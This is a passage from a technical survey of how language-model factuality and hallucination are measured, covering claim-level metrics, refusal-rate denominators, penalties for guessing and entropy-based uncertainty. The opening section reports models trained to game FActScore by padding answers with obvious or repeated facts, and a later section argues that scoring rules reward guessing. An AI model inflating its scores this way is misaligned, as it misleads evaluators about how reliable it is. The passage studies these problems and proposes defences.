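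Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested how far a model could exploit this. They trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write bad biographies in two styles, one that states only the obvious and one that keeps rephrasing easy facts. The last column below shows the scores after applying a filter the researchers designed.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with filter |
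|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than an ordinary Mistral biography by making obvious statements. It scored badly when it used repetition instead, probably because a model needs some information about a person before it can repeat it.

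The filter works as follows:

1. The evaluator lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "[name] is a person" and "[name] breathes".
2. An entailment model estimates how probable each claim *c* is, given each statement *h* on the list. The claim's weight is its smallest surprise: w(*c*) = min over *h* of −log P(*c* | *h*). A claim that is certain has weight 0, and one with a probability of 1% has weight 4.6.
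3. An algorithm selects the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim entails another. It also limits how many of them may fail to follow from the text.
4. The score is the share of the selected claims that the source supports.

In the padded Moreau text, the filter should remove the three trivial truths and bring the score back to 50%. The filter also discourages hedging. If a model doesn't know the year and writes that Moreau won the prize in both 1988 and 1989, a splitter would produce one true claim and one false one. The filter can instead keep the combined claim, which is false.

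Ordinary Mistral biographies lost only four points, so padding distorts scores only slightly for models that haven't learned to exploit it. The risk is greater when developers train models to maximize factual precision. On medical questions, the filter also lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, so filtered and unfiltered scores are not comparable.

### Claims that lose their context

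Splitting a text into claims can also remove context needed to interpret them. Even if the splitter replaces "she" with "Moreau", a page about a different Moreau might support the resulting claim, "Moreau taught in Oslo".

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, propose a slightly larger unit, the *molecular fact*, which is a claim with just enough detail to identify its subject uniquely. They use GPT-4 Turbo to determine whether other people share the subject's name and which detail, such as a profession or birth year, would tell them apart. The model then adds that detail to the claim.

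The test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. An automatic checker compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of all the namesakes. The checker got credit only if it agreed with the human label and relied on the right person's page.

| Form of claim | Average length in words | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, supported claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims |
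|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | 7.6 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten with SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |
| Molecular fact | 15.0 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |

All three kinds of rewriting helped. Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, which matter most to someone looking for errors. But the figures imply that only about 116 claims were unsupported, and the checker still got about three in five of those wrong.

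Adding too much context causes the opposite problem. Suppose a splitter rewrites a claim as "Ada Moreau, who won the Keller Prize in 1989, taught in Oslo." The claim about Oslo was true, but the wrong prize date makes the new sentence false. If the splitter added the same phrase to the claims about Lyon and Vienna, the text's factuality would fall from 50% to 0%, and an editor could no longer tell which original claim was false. In a second experiment, Gunjal and Durrett generated evidence that left out one of the added details. They judged that needless detail made the checker reject 9.6% of claims from the simple prompt, but only 1.7% of claims from SAFE's prompt.

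Another option is to leave the claim short and show the judge the full text beside it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that this repaired claims broken up by a rigid template of slots such as who, what and when, but that with atomic facts it only shifted the balance between types of error.

### True facts in a false text

A text can be false as a whole even if every claim keeps its meaning. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. Llama-2-13b-chat gave the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the football figure's year of death, 1970, as if they belonged to one man. Wikipedia supports both dates, so the text scored 100%. Min and colleagues avoided such cases by choosing people whose names match a single Wikipedia page.

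Chiang and Lee's version of the metric, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It links each group to the best-matching Wikipedia page and checks the group's facts against that page only. Human annotators applied both metrics to 100 biographies from each of three models, which were given search results that might mix up several people.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count, per text | People actually described, per text |
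|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT's answers usually made clear that they described two people. Llama's almost never did, and its score fell by 16 points, which put it behind Tulu. This reversal is less certain than it looks, because Tulu was already half a point ahead on ordinary FActScore when a language model graded the same texts. The automatic D-FActScores were also up to eight points higher than the human ones.

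Grouping facts by person does not capture other relations between the facts. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence that wrongly presents Mount Fuji's height as the reason for Tokyo's population. Both facts are true, so neither metric would penalize the sentence.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test in which only the order of events is wrong. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence. GPT-4o-mini split correct summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled them and wrote new summaries in the shuffled order. In the easiest cases, 80% to 90% of event pairs were in the wrong order, and in the hardest, 5% to 15%. The benchmark has 1,303 stories. People who checked a sample found that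 nearly all of the new summaries had the same events but a different meaning.

The table gives each evaluator's AUROC for telling correct summaries from reordered ones.

| Evaluator | Unit of scoring | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 64.2% |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 56.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | Sentence | 55.9% |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic fact | 50.5% |

FActScore did no better than chance, and a stronger judge would not change that, because each fact is still true after the events are shuffled. GPT-4o-mini did better when it read the whole text, though not well, and current models might do much better. Zheng and colleagues propose a metric that checks the order of events as well as the facts. They report that it beats existing metrics based on smaller units by over 8%.

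Omissions can also mislead. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) used a judge model to decide whether the facts left after a discussion between language models would give readers a seriously wrong picture. Discussions that kept more facts misled less often, but the correlations were only −0.26 for ethics and −0.31 for news. Which facts were lost also mattered, since dropping a caveat or counterevidence can do more harm than dropping a detail.

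*RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, defines misleadingness by comparing the interpretation a message encourages with the one the evidence warrants, regardless of whether the individual statements are true. *JANUS* (2026) applies older research on paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) to language models. A count of supported claims can't measure misleadingness or paltering, however carefully one splits the text.

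### Rewarding completeness

Precision favours short answers, so Wei and colleagues combined it with a measure of how much a response contains. Their benchmark, LongFact, has prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers. If a response has *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones:

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall at *K* = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall at *K* / (precision + recall at *K*), or 0 if *S* is 0

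*K* is the number of supported claims at which a response counts as complete. The table uses *K* = 4 and treats true claims as supported.

| Text | Supported claims | Precision | Recall at 4 | F1@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Moreau was born in Lyon" | 1 of 1 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| The four-claim text | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same with three trivial truths | 5 of 7 | 71% | 100% | 83% |

Under F1@*K*, the single true statement scores below the text with two errors, which is reasonable if the reader wanted a biography. But trivial claims raise recall as well as precision. F1@*K* is also only a rough substitute for factual recall, because it counts any *K* supported claims as complete coverage. Jiang and colleagues object that more facts do not always mean better recall.

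The choice of *K* can also largely determine the result. In the LongFact results that Bang and colleagues cite, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with a *K* of 64 and 66.4 with a *K* of 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but its F1@64 was 73.5 because its answers were short. If we treat these averages as one typical response, its recall was about 61%, or 39 supported claims.

VeriScore, the metric of Song and colleagues, uses the same formula but changes what counts as a claim. It extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, and leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. GPT-4's stories yielded about three verifiable claims per 100 sentences, compared with about 208 for its biographies. A metric that tries to verify everything would penalise stories for their fictional content. Annotators preferred VeriScore's list of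 claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

VeriScore then searches Google for each claim. When people judged 320 claims against the search results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so most of its "unsupported" claims are inconclusive.

VeriScore sets *K*, the number of supported claims a response needs for full recall, to the median number of claims that the tested models make in a given domain. Adding a model that makes many claims can therefore lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore but sets *K* to the median number of *supported* claims, so two papers can report different VeriScores for identical answers. For example, if a typical response has 20 claims, 12 of them supported, its F1 is 60% when *K* is 20 and 75% when *K* is 12.

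### One grave error among many claims

Suppose a model answers a question about a medicine with 20 claims, of which 19 are true. Factual precision is 95% whether the false claim gives the wrong year of approval or a dose ten times too high. FActScore, D-FActScore and VeriScore all score these two errors the same.

An evaluator could weight the claims instead. If *w* is a claim's weight, and *s* is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise:

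weighted precision = Σ *w* · *s* / Σ *w*

If the dose has a weight of 20 and everything else has a weight of 1, the answer with the wrong year scores 97% and the one with the wrong dose scores 49%. Someone has to choose the weights, and a doctor would choose different ones from a historian of medicine.

Jiang and colleagues let users supply weights that reflect their needs, but the default weights measure how surprising a claim is, not how much harm it could do. The weights also only determine which claims the filter selects. Every selected claim then counts equally, so the wrong dose and the wrong year would still lower the score by the same amount.

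### Choosing a unit

An editor who wants to correct a text needs a small unit. Marked spans are the most precise, since they show which words to change. Atomic facts also work if each one can be traced back to its place in the text. A sentence is often enough for an editor who will reread it anyway, but a plain true-or-false label hides how much of it is wrong. (The SelfCheckGPT data has three labels for sentences, partly for this reason.)

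Atomic facts are usually the best unit for comparing models on long answers, provided that the evaluator uses the same splitter, judge and source for every model and reports the number of claims beside the score. Whole responses are harder to compare because longer ones have more chances to contain an error. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true and errors are independent, about 90% of five-claim answers are free of errors, but only 45% of 40-claim answers are. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the gap smaller. Whole responses are a fair unit when the answers are of similar length, or when the evaluator wants to penalise any answer that contains an error.

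Deciding whether to release a response requires a verdict on the whole response, because one wrong dose among many true statements can harm a patient. A judge that reads the whole response can also notice merged people and misplaced events. But blocking every response in which a checker rejects a claim would also block many true responses. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, again with independent errors, only 13% of entirely true 40-claim responses would get through. It would be more practical to block a response automatically only when a flagged claim could do serious harm, and to send other flagged claims to an editor.

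## Short factual questions and refusals to answer

Splitting a biography into claims leaves room for dispute about what to count. Many developers avoid this problem by asking short questions with one checkable answer, so each response gets one label. These tests measure factuality by comparing each response with an answer verified in advance. But a model can also decline to answer, and the published "hallucination rate" depends heavily on how the publisher counts refusals.

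### Right, wrong and not attempted

OpenAI released the best-known set of such questions, SimpleQA, in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. (LongFact comes from a different team, whose first author is also called Wei.) Two people answered each question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two answers matched. A third person's check of 1,000 questions suggested that about 3% were still flawed.

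A ChatGPT judge compares each response with the reference and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The line between the last two is partly a matter of choice. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing errors and near-duplicates (119 of the originals concerned the founding dates of Colombian municipalities). They also changed the judge's instructions. Suppose the question is when Ada Moreau won the Keller Prize and the reference is 1988. The two sets of instructions imply these grades:

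| Response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Correct | Correct |
| I think 1989, but I'm not sure | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Either 1988 or 1989 | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| More than 30 years ago | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| I don't know | Not attempted | Not attempted |

A model that lists several guesses has fewer answers marked incorrect under the newer instructions, even if its responses are the same. *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three grades but has its judge mark incomplete answers as incorrect, whereas the original definition grades an answer "not attempted" if it omits part of the reference without contradicting it.

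### Three denominators

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right and 15 wrong and declines 5. Model B gets 40 right and 20 wrong and declines 40. There are at least three ways to turn their wrong answers into a rate:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B | Question the rate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 15/100 = 15% | 20/100 = 20% | How often does a person who asks such questions get a wrong answer? |
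| Attempted questions | 15/95 = 16% | 20/60 = 33% | If the model gives an answer, how likely is it to be wrong? |
| Questions not answered correctly | 15/20 = 75% | 20/60 = 33% | When the model fails to give the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one instead of declining? |

Model A is right more often and wrong less often, yet its rate in the last row is more than twice as high because each right answer shrinks the denominator. If A learned the answers to the five questions it declined, it would have 85 right and 15 wrong, and its rate would rise from 75% to 100% with no new errors.

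The last rate is still useful because it measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it can't produce the correct answer. But the two models' rates cover different questions. A's 20 failures are probably on the hardest questions in the set, while B's 60 include many questions that A answered correctly. A fairer comparison of this tendency would use only the questions that neither model answered correctly.

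The choice matters for real models too. Haas and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 without search, and their results imply the following:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55.3% | 19.2% |
| Wrong | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Not attempted | 1.1% | 64.5% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 44% | 46% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 98% | 20% |

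The two models were about equally unreliable when they answered, and differed mainly in how often they answered. FActScore and the Vectara leaderboard both leave refusals out of the denominator, so a rate calculated that way would not show this difference.

### What publishers report

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) treats the error rate, the percentage of all questions answered wrongly, as the hallucination rate. It quotes SimpleQA results from the GPT-5 system card, in which gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. If the rate were calculated only over questions not answered correctly, it would be 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini, instead of 26% and 75%.

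Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses that other denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative sources. Each model answers without search and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then gives each answer one of four grades. The extra grade, "partially correct", is for answers at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8.

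If *c* answers are correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect, and the model declines *a* questions, the two main scores are:

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index, which the company now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100. The table combines results from the paper, Artificial Analysis' spring 2026 rankings and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company's revised question set, launched in October 2026. Some percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores.

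| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% |

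GPT-5.5 was right more often and wrong less often than GPT-5, but its hallucination rate was higher. Jackson and colleagues class Claude 4.5 Haiku among the models with "higher reliability", yet its definite answers were wrong about as often as GPT-5's; it just gave far fewer of them. About 22% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers are false, but its hallucination rate is 69%, which a reader might take to mean that most are. The choice of denominator hardly matters for Gemini 4 Carbon, because it made few errors by any count.

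A model can also get a very low hallucination rate by declining almost every question, even if it can answer very few correctly. In September 2026, on the older question set, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44. The net score has a similar weakness, since a model that declined every question would score 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested.

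### Does scoring reward guessing?

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this teaches models to guess. If *q* is a model's chance of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always at least as good. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine graded this way. Developers tune and select models by such scores, so the researchers think a few specialised hallucination tests can't reverse the incentive.

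They also explain why models lack some facts and may guess them. A model can't work out a person's birthday from patterns the way it can learn spelling. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. With a penalty of *L*, the expected score from guessing is:

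*q* − (1 − *q*)*L*

This is above zero only if *q* exceeds *L* / (1 + *L*). An evaluator who wants the model to answer only when it is more than 75% sure should therefore deduct three points. (The 2025 paper gives two, but its own formula gives three.) Applied to the results on SimpleQA Verified, the penalties have a large effect:

| Model should answer if more than | Penalty | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
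|---|---|---|---|
| 0% sure | 0 | 55.3 | 19.2 |
| 50% sure | 1 | 11.7 | 2.9 |
| 75% sure | 3 | −75.5 | −29.7 |
| 90% sure | 9 | −337.1 | −127.5 |

The two models would tie at a penalty of about 1.3. Below that Gemini's extra knowledge wins, and above it Claude's caution does.

Penalties of this kind are an old idea, and Wei and colleagues had already suggested one for SimpleQA. They saw that their own summary score encourages guessing. It is an F-score that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted ones:

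F-score = 2 × right / (2 × right + 2 × wrong + not attempted)

A guess raises a model's expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than roughly half the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. A guess with at least an even chance of being right always raises the expected score.

Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty for an error, and that existing mainstream benchmarks should adopt this practice. The models in the table above weren't told the penalty, so it is hard to fault them for misjudging the risk. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version published in *Nature*, tested the proposal on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested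 a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

Without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With penalties of 1, 3 and 9 stated in the prompt, it raised every model's score. Scores also rose at a penalty of zero, but there the researchers used a different procedure, which picked the better of two answers and never declined, so that result is little evidence about the safeguard itself. Kalai and colleagues report that without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt stated the penalty, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

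The experiment shows which scoring rules favour a cautious method, but not that leaderboards caused the models to guess, since nobody trained a model under the two kinds of scoring and compared the results. Developers can evidently resist the incentive, because OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Still, the argument about expected scores is sound. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats it and adds that training can go wrong in the same way if it rewards confident, detailed answers over accurate ones.

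The size of the penalty is more contested. Jackson and colleagues cite the 2025 paper as a reason for their index, which deducts one point per error. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues reply that the resulting 50% threshold doesn't suit every use, though it is arguably better than no penalty. They note that a mistake about the capacity of a lift matters more than a made-up acronym. Jackson and colleagues worry that their penalty may be too harsh and suggest half a point, which would lower the threshold to 33%. The right penalty depends on what the user will do with the answer, so an evaluator could publish the three percentages and let readers apply their own penalty.

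### Hard questions and ordinary use

SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be difficult, so a model's error rate on the benchmark is not its error rate on users' questions. The question writers saw four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to start again unless at least one response was wrong. When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. Finally, they dropped 73 questions that the leading models all got right, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 58.4 to 55.6.

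The problem remains even when a test starts from users' real interests. Cheng and colleagues based the FACTS test of factual recall on questions that many users care about, but kept only those that were still hard for models. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its October 2026 set, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

Suppose 90% of users' questions are easy and 10% are hard. Model A gets 1% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones wrong, while model B gets 3% and 30% wrong. In ordinary use, their error rates are 4.9% and 5.7%, so A is slightly better. On a benchmark of only the hard questions, their error rates would be 40% and 30%, and B would rank higher.

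Selecting questions that are hard for particular models can also favour other models. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA, and Claude Opus 4's and Claude Sonnet 4's were each at least four points lower, while o4-mini's was 2.9 points higher. Haas and colleagues had used GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model to pick hard questions, which may explain part of these differences.

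The test conditions also differ from ordinary use. Models score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when they can search the web, as many chatbots now can. Few users begin by telling the model that it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong. Web search can make real questions easier to answer than the test's, but real questions can also be harder because some are vague or rest on a false assumption. Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their classification of models to question sets of a different difficulty.

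### From short answers to long ones

Wei and colleagues left open whether models that do well on short questions also make fewer errors in long answers. Some connection is plausible because both tasks draw on the same stored knowledge. But a short question determines which fact the model must supply, while a model writing a biography can leave out a date it hasn't learned.

Results for two OpenAI models suggest that the connection between accuracy on short questions and accuracy in longer answers can be weak. On SimpleQA Verified, o3 got 48% of the questions wrong and GPT-4o got 63% wrong, both without search. But in the biographies that OpenAI graded for its GPT-5 system card, also without web access, o3 made over four times as many errors per claim as GPT-4o. The two tests used different graders and perhaps different versions of the models, and o3 may have attempted more detail. Two models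 are also too few to establish a general rule.

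## Model uncertainty at the level of single words

A model that loses points for wrong answers needs a way to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The probabilities it computes before choosing each word may help. They are a by-product of generation, so collecting them takes almost no extra computation and requires no reference. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) tested whether these probabilities predict hallucinations in image captions and in sentences written from tables. The study measured faithfulness, since it counted text as hallucinated if the image or table did not support it.

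### Entropy

*Entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are. If p(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, given the input and the words so far, then:

H = −Σ p(*v*) log p(*v*)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 if one token has all the probability, 0.69 if two tokens share it equally and 1.10 if three do.

One might expect more entropy to mean more risk, but the two need not rise together. Suppose a model is summarising the source on Ada Moreau, a chemist who studied in Geneva, and treat each word as one token:

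| Words so far | Probabilities of the next word | Entropy | Chance of a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreau was a | chemist 50%, scientist 50% | 0.69 | 0% |
| She studied in | Vienna 50%, Geneva 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| She studied in | Vienna 98%, Geneva 2% | 0.10 | 98% |

Xiao and Wang explain this by splitting the sum into suitable and unsuitable tokens. Dividing probability between two suitable words raises entropy without raising the risk of hallucination. If that risk is near zero, the unsuitable tokens must add very little to the entropy. But they can also add little when a hallucination is likely, since "Vienna" at 98% contributes only 0.02. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well entropy tracks hallucination.

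Entropy also doesn't depend on which word the model chooses. In the last row, it is 0.10 whether the model writes "Vienna" or "Geneva". Some studies instead use the negative log-likelihood of the chosen token, −log p, which is 0.02 for "Vienna" and 3.91 for "Geneva". By this measure, the unsupported word, "Vienna", looks much less likely to be a hallucination than the supported one.

### Spread and disagreement

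Xiao and Wang wanted to know whether the source of the uncertainty matters. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is inherent in the data, as when several words would do equally well. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge. To separate them, the researchers trained an ensemble, which is a group of models of the same design, and compared their predictions. For *M* models:

total = entropy of the models' averaged probabilities

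aleatoric = (1/*M*) Σ entropy of each model's own probabilities

epistemic = total − aleatoric

In their example, three models choose between three tokens:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model is undecided | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Each model favours a different token | 98%, 1%, 1% | 1%, 98%, 1% | 1%, 1%, 98% | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

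The averaged probabilities are a third each in both rows, so total entropy is the same. When each model favours a different token, any one model would have a low entropy of 0.11, and only comparing the models reveals the uncertainty. An ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members have learned, because their predictions would match.

### Image captions

Xiao and Wang trained four captioning models on MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs with labels for the objects in them. In all four, the share of hallucinated objects rose with entropy. The researchers then checked 400 captions per model by hand to see whether the verbs suited the pictures. The table gives the percentage of unsuitable verbs in each entropy band.

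| Entropy | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.8 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.99% |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.94% | 5.48% |
| 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.27% | 3.39% | 1.92% | 6.58% |
| 2.4 to 3.2 | 12.86% | 6.58% | 12.77% | 8.82% |
| 3.2 to 4.0 | 15.71% | 12.07% | 17.24% | 12.00% |
| Above 4.0 | 31.03% | 22.03% | 25.53% | 43.75% |

The trend is clear, but most verbs were suitable even in the top band. The 43.75% figure probably rests on very few cases. Seven verbs out of 16 would give exactly this figure, and with a sample that small the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 67%.

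The hallucination rates within each entropy band also don't show how the models rank overall. The Transformer had the highest rate at high entropy but hallucinated the smallest share of objects in total, presumably because few of its predictions were that uncertain.

Individual words show how loose the connection is. One BUTD caption correctly mentioned a motorcycle, but with an entropy of 4.80, apparently because vines covered it. Another caption mistook candles for a cake, with an entropy of 5.29. (The researchers say that they picked these examples by hand.)

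Hallucination had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.36 with epistemic uncertainty and 0.13 to 0.30 with aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic correlation was higher for every model, though only slightly for FC (0.313 against 0.299).

These correlations may be more informative than Xiao and Wang suggest by calling them weak. A correlation with a rare event is low even when a score separates the cases well. If 5.5% of objects are hallucinated, and the scores for hallucinated and other objects follow bell curves of the same width, BUTD's correlations of 0.334 and 0.228 correspond to AUROCs of about 86% and 77%. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the figures suggest that epistemic uncertainty was a useful warning sign.

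### Sentences about tables

The other experiment used ToTTo, a dataset of Wikipedia tables with one-sentence descriptions. Xiao and Wang averaged the entropy over each sentence their model wrote, then compared the 5% of sentences with the highest averages, the middle 5% and the lowest 5%.

| Average entropy | Faithful | Fluent | Less coverage than the human sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.04 to 0.27) | 99.0% | 100.0% | 22.2% |
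| Medium (0.83 to 0.89) | 78.9% | 87.3% | 35.2% |
| High (1.83 to 3.74) | 41.3% | 46.0% | 79.4% |

Faithfulness fell steeply as entropy rose, but fluency fell almost as steeply, so entropy may simply have picked out tables on which the model did badly in every way. If every faithful sentence was also fluent, then 90% of the fluent sentences were faithful at both medium and high entropy, and loss of fluency would account for the whole drop in faithfulness between those two groups. The study doesn't report how many sentences were both faithful and fluent, so readers can't check this. Comparing only the extremes and the exact middle of the entropy range also makes the relationship look tidier than it would across all sentences.

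### Penalising uncertainty

If uncertain words are more often hallucinated, a system could avoid them as it writes. Language models often generate text by *beam search*, which extends several candidate texts one token at a time and keeps those with the highest log-probability. Xiao and Wang subtract a penalty from each candidate *y* for the input *x*:

score(*y*) = log p(*y* | *x*) − λ · u(*y* | *x*)

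Here u is the candidate's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose "She studied in Vienna" has a log-probability of −1.0 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.08, while "She studied abroad" has −2.2 and 0.01. Without a penalty, the model writes the first sentence. With a λ of 20, the scores are −2.6 and −2.4, so it writes the second, which is vaguer but happens to be correct.

The next table gives results for BUTD. The last two columns of counts follow from the published totals and percentages. The weights for the two kinds of uncertainty aren't comparable, because epistemic uncertainty values are much smaller.

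| Penalty | λ | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated | Hallucinated objects | Correct objects | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7,328 | 5.5% | 403 | 6,925 | 0% |
| Epistemic | 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 290 | 6,622 | 1.5% |
| Epistemic | 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 234 | 6,259 | 4.6% |
| Aleatoric | 1 | 6,800 | 4.7% | 320 | 6,480 | 1.0% |
| Aleatoric | 4 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 178 | 4,171 | 28.4% |

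The strongest epistemic penalty removed about 170 hallucinated objects and 670 correct ones, or about four correct objects for each hallucinated one. That is much better than deleting objects at random, which would remove about 17 correct objects for each hallucinated one. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the reader. The human captions mention only 6,114 objects, so a caption with fewer objects isn't necessarily worse, but the penalty also made the generated captions less like the human ones.

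A heavy aleatoric penalty damaged the captions far more. More than a quarter of them were generic, such as a statement that there was no image to describe. That statement is false, but it names no object, so it can't raise the object hallucination rate.

The penalty's benefit on tables is uncertain. Faithfulness was 79% without a penalty, 84% with a λ of 10 and 80% with a λ of 20. With only 100 sentences per setting, a difference of five points is well within sampling error. Fluency fell from 92% to 83% and then to 73%, a drop too large to put down to chance. The penalty did remove some nonsense, such as the phrase "for his performance in janet gaynor" at the end of a sentence about Janet Gaynor winning an Academy Award. But in another case, the heavier penalty removed the correct information that a score of 164 came from the 2008 Olympics.

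### Token probabilities in large models

Few researchers can afford to train five copies of a large language model. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that most work has moved to cheaper approximations because of this cost, and argues that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is too crude for these models. Much of the recent token-level work therefore uses the probabilities of a single model, which can't measure disagreement between models.

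*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, from a Llama model with one billion parameters to GPT-4.1, on eight sets of questions. A small judge model, GPT-4.1-nano, labelled which answers were hallucinated. Tokens in hallucinated answers had a different distribution of entropy than tokens in other answers in 72 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, but the difference was small. In the median case, the share of tokens below any given entropy differed between the two groups by at most ten percentage points.

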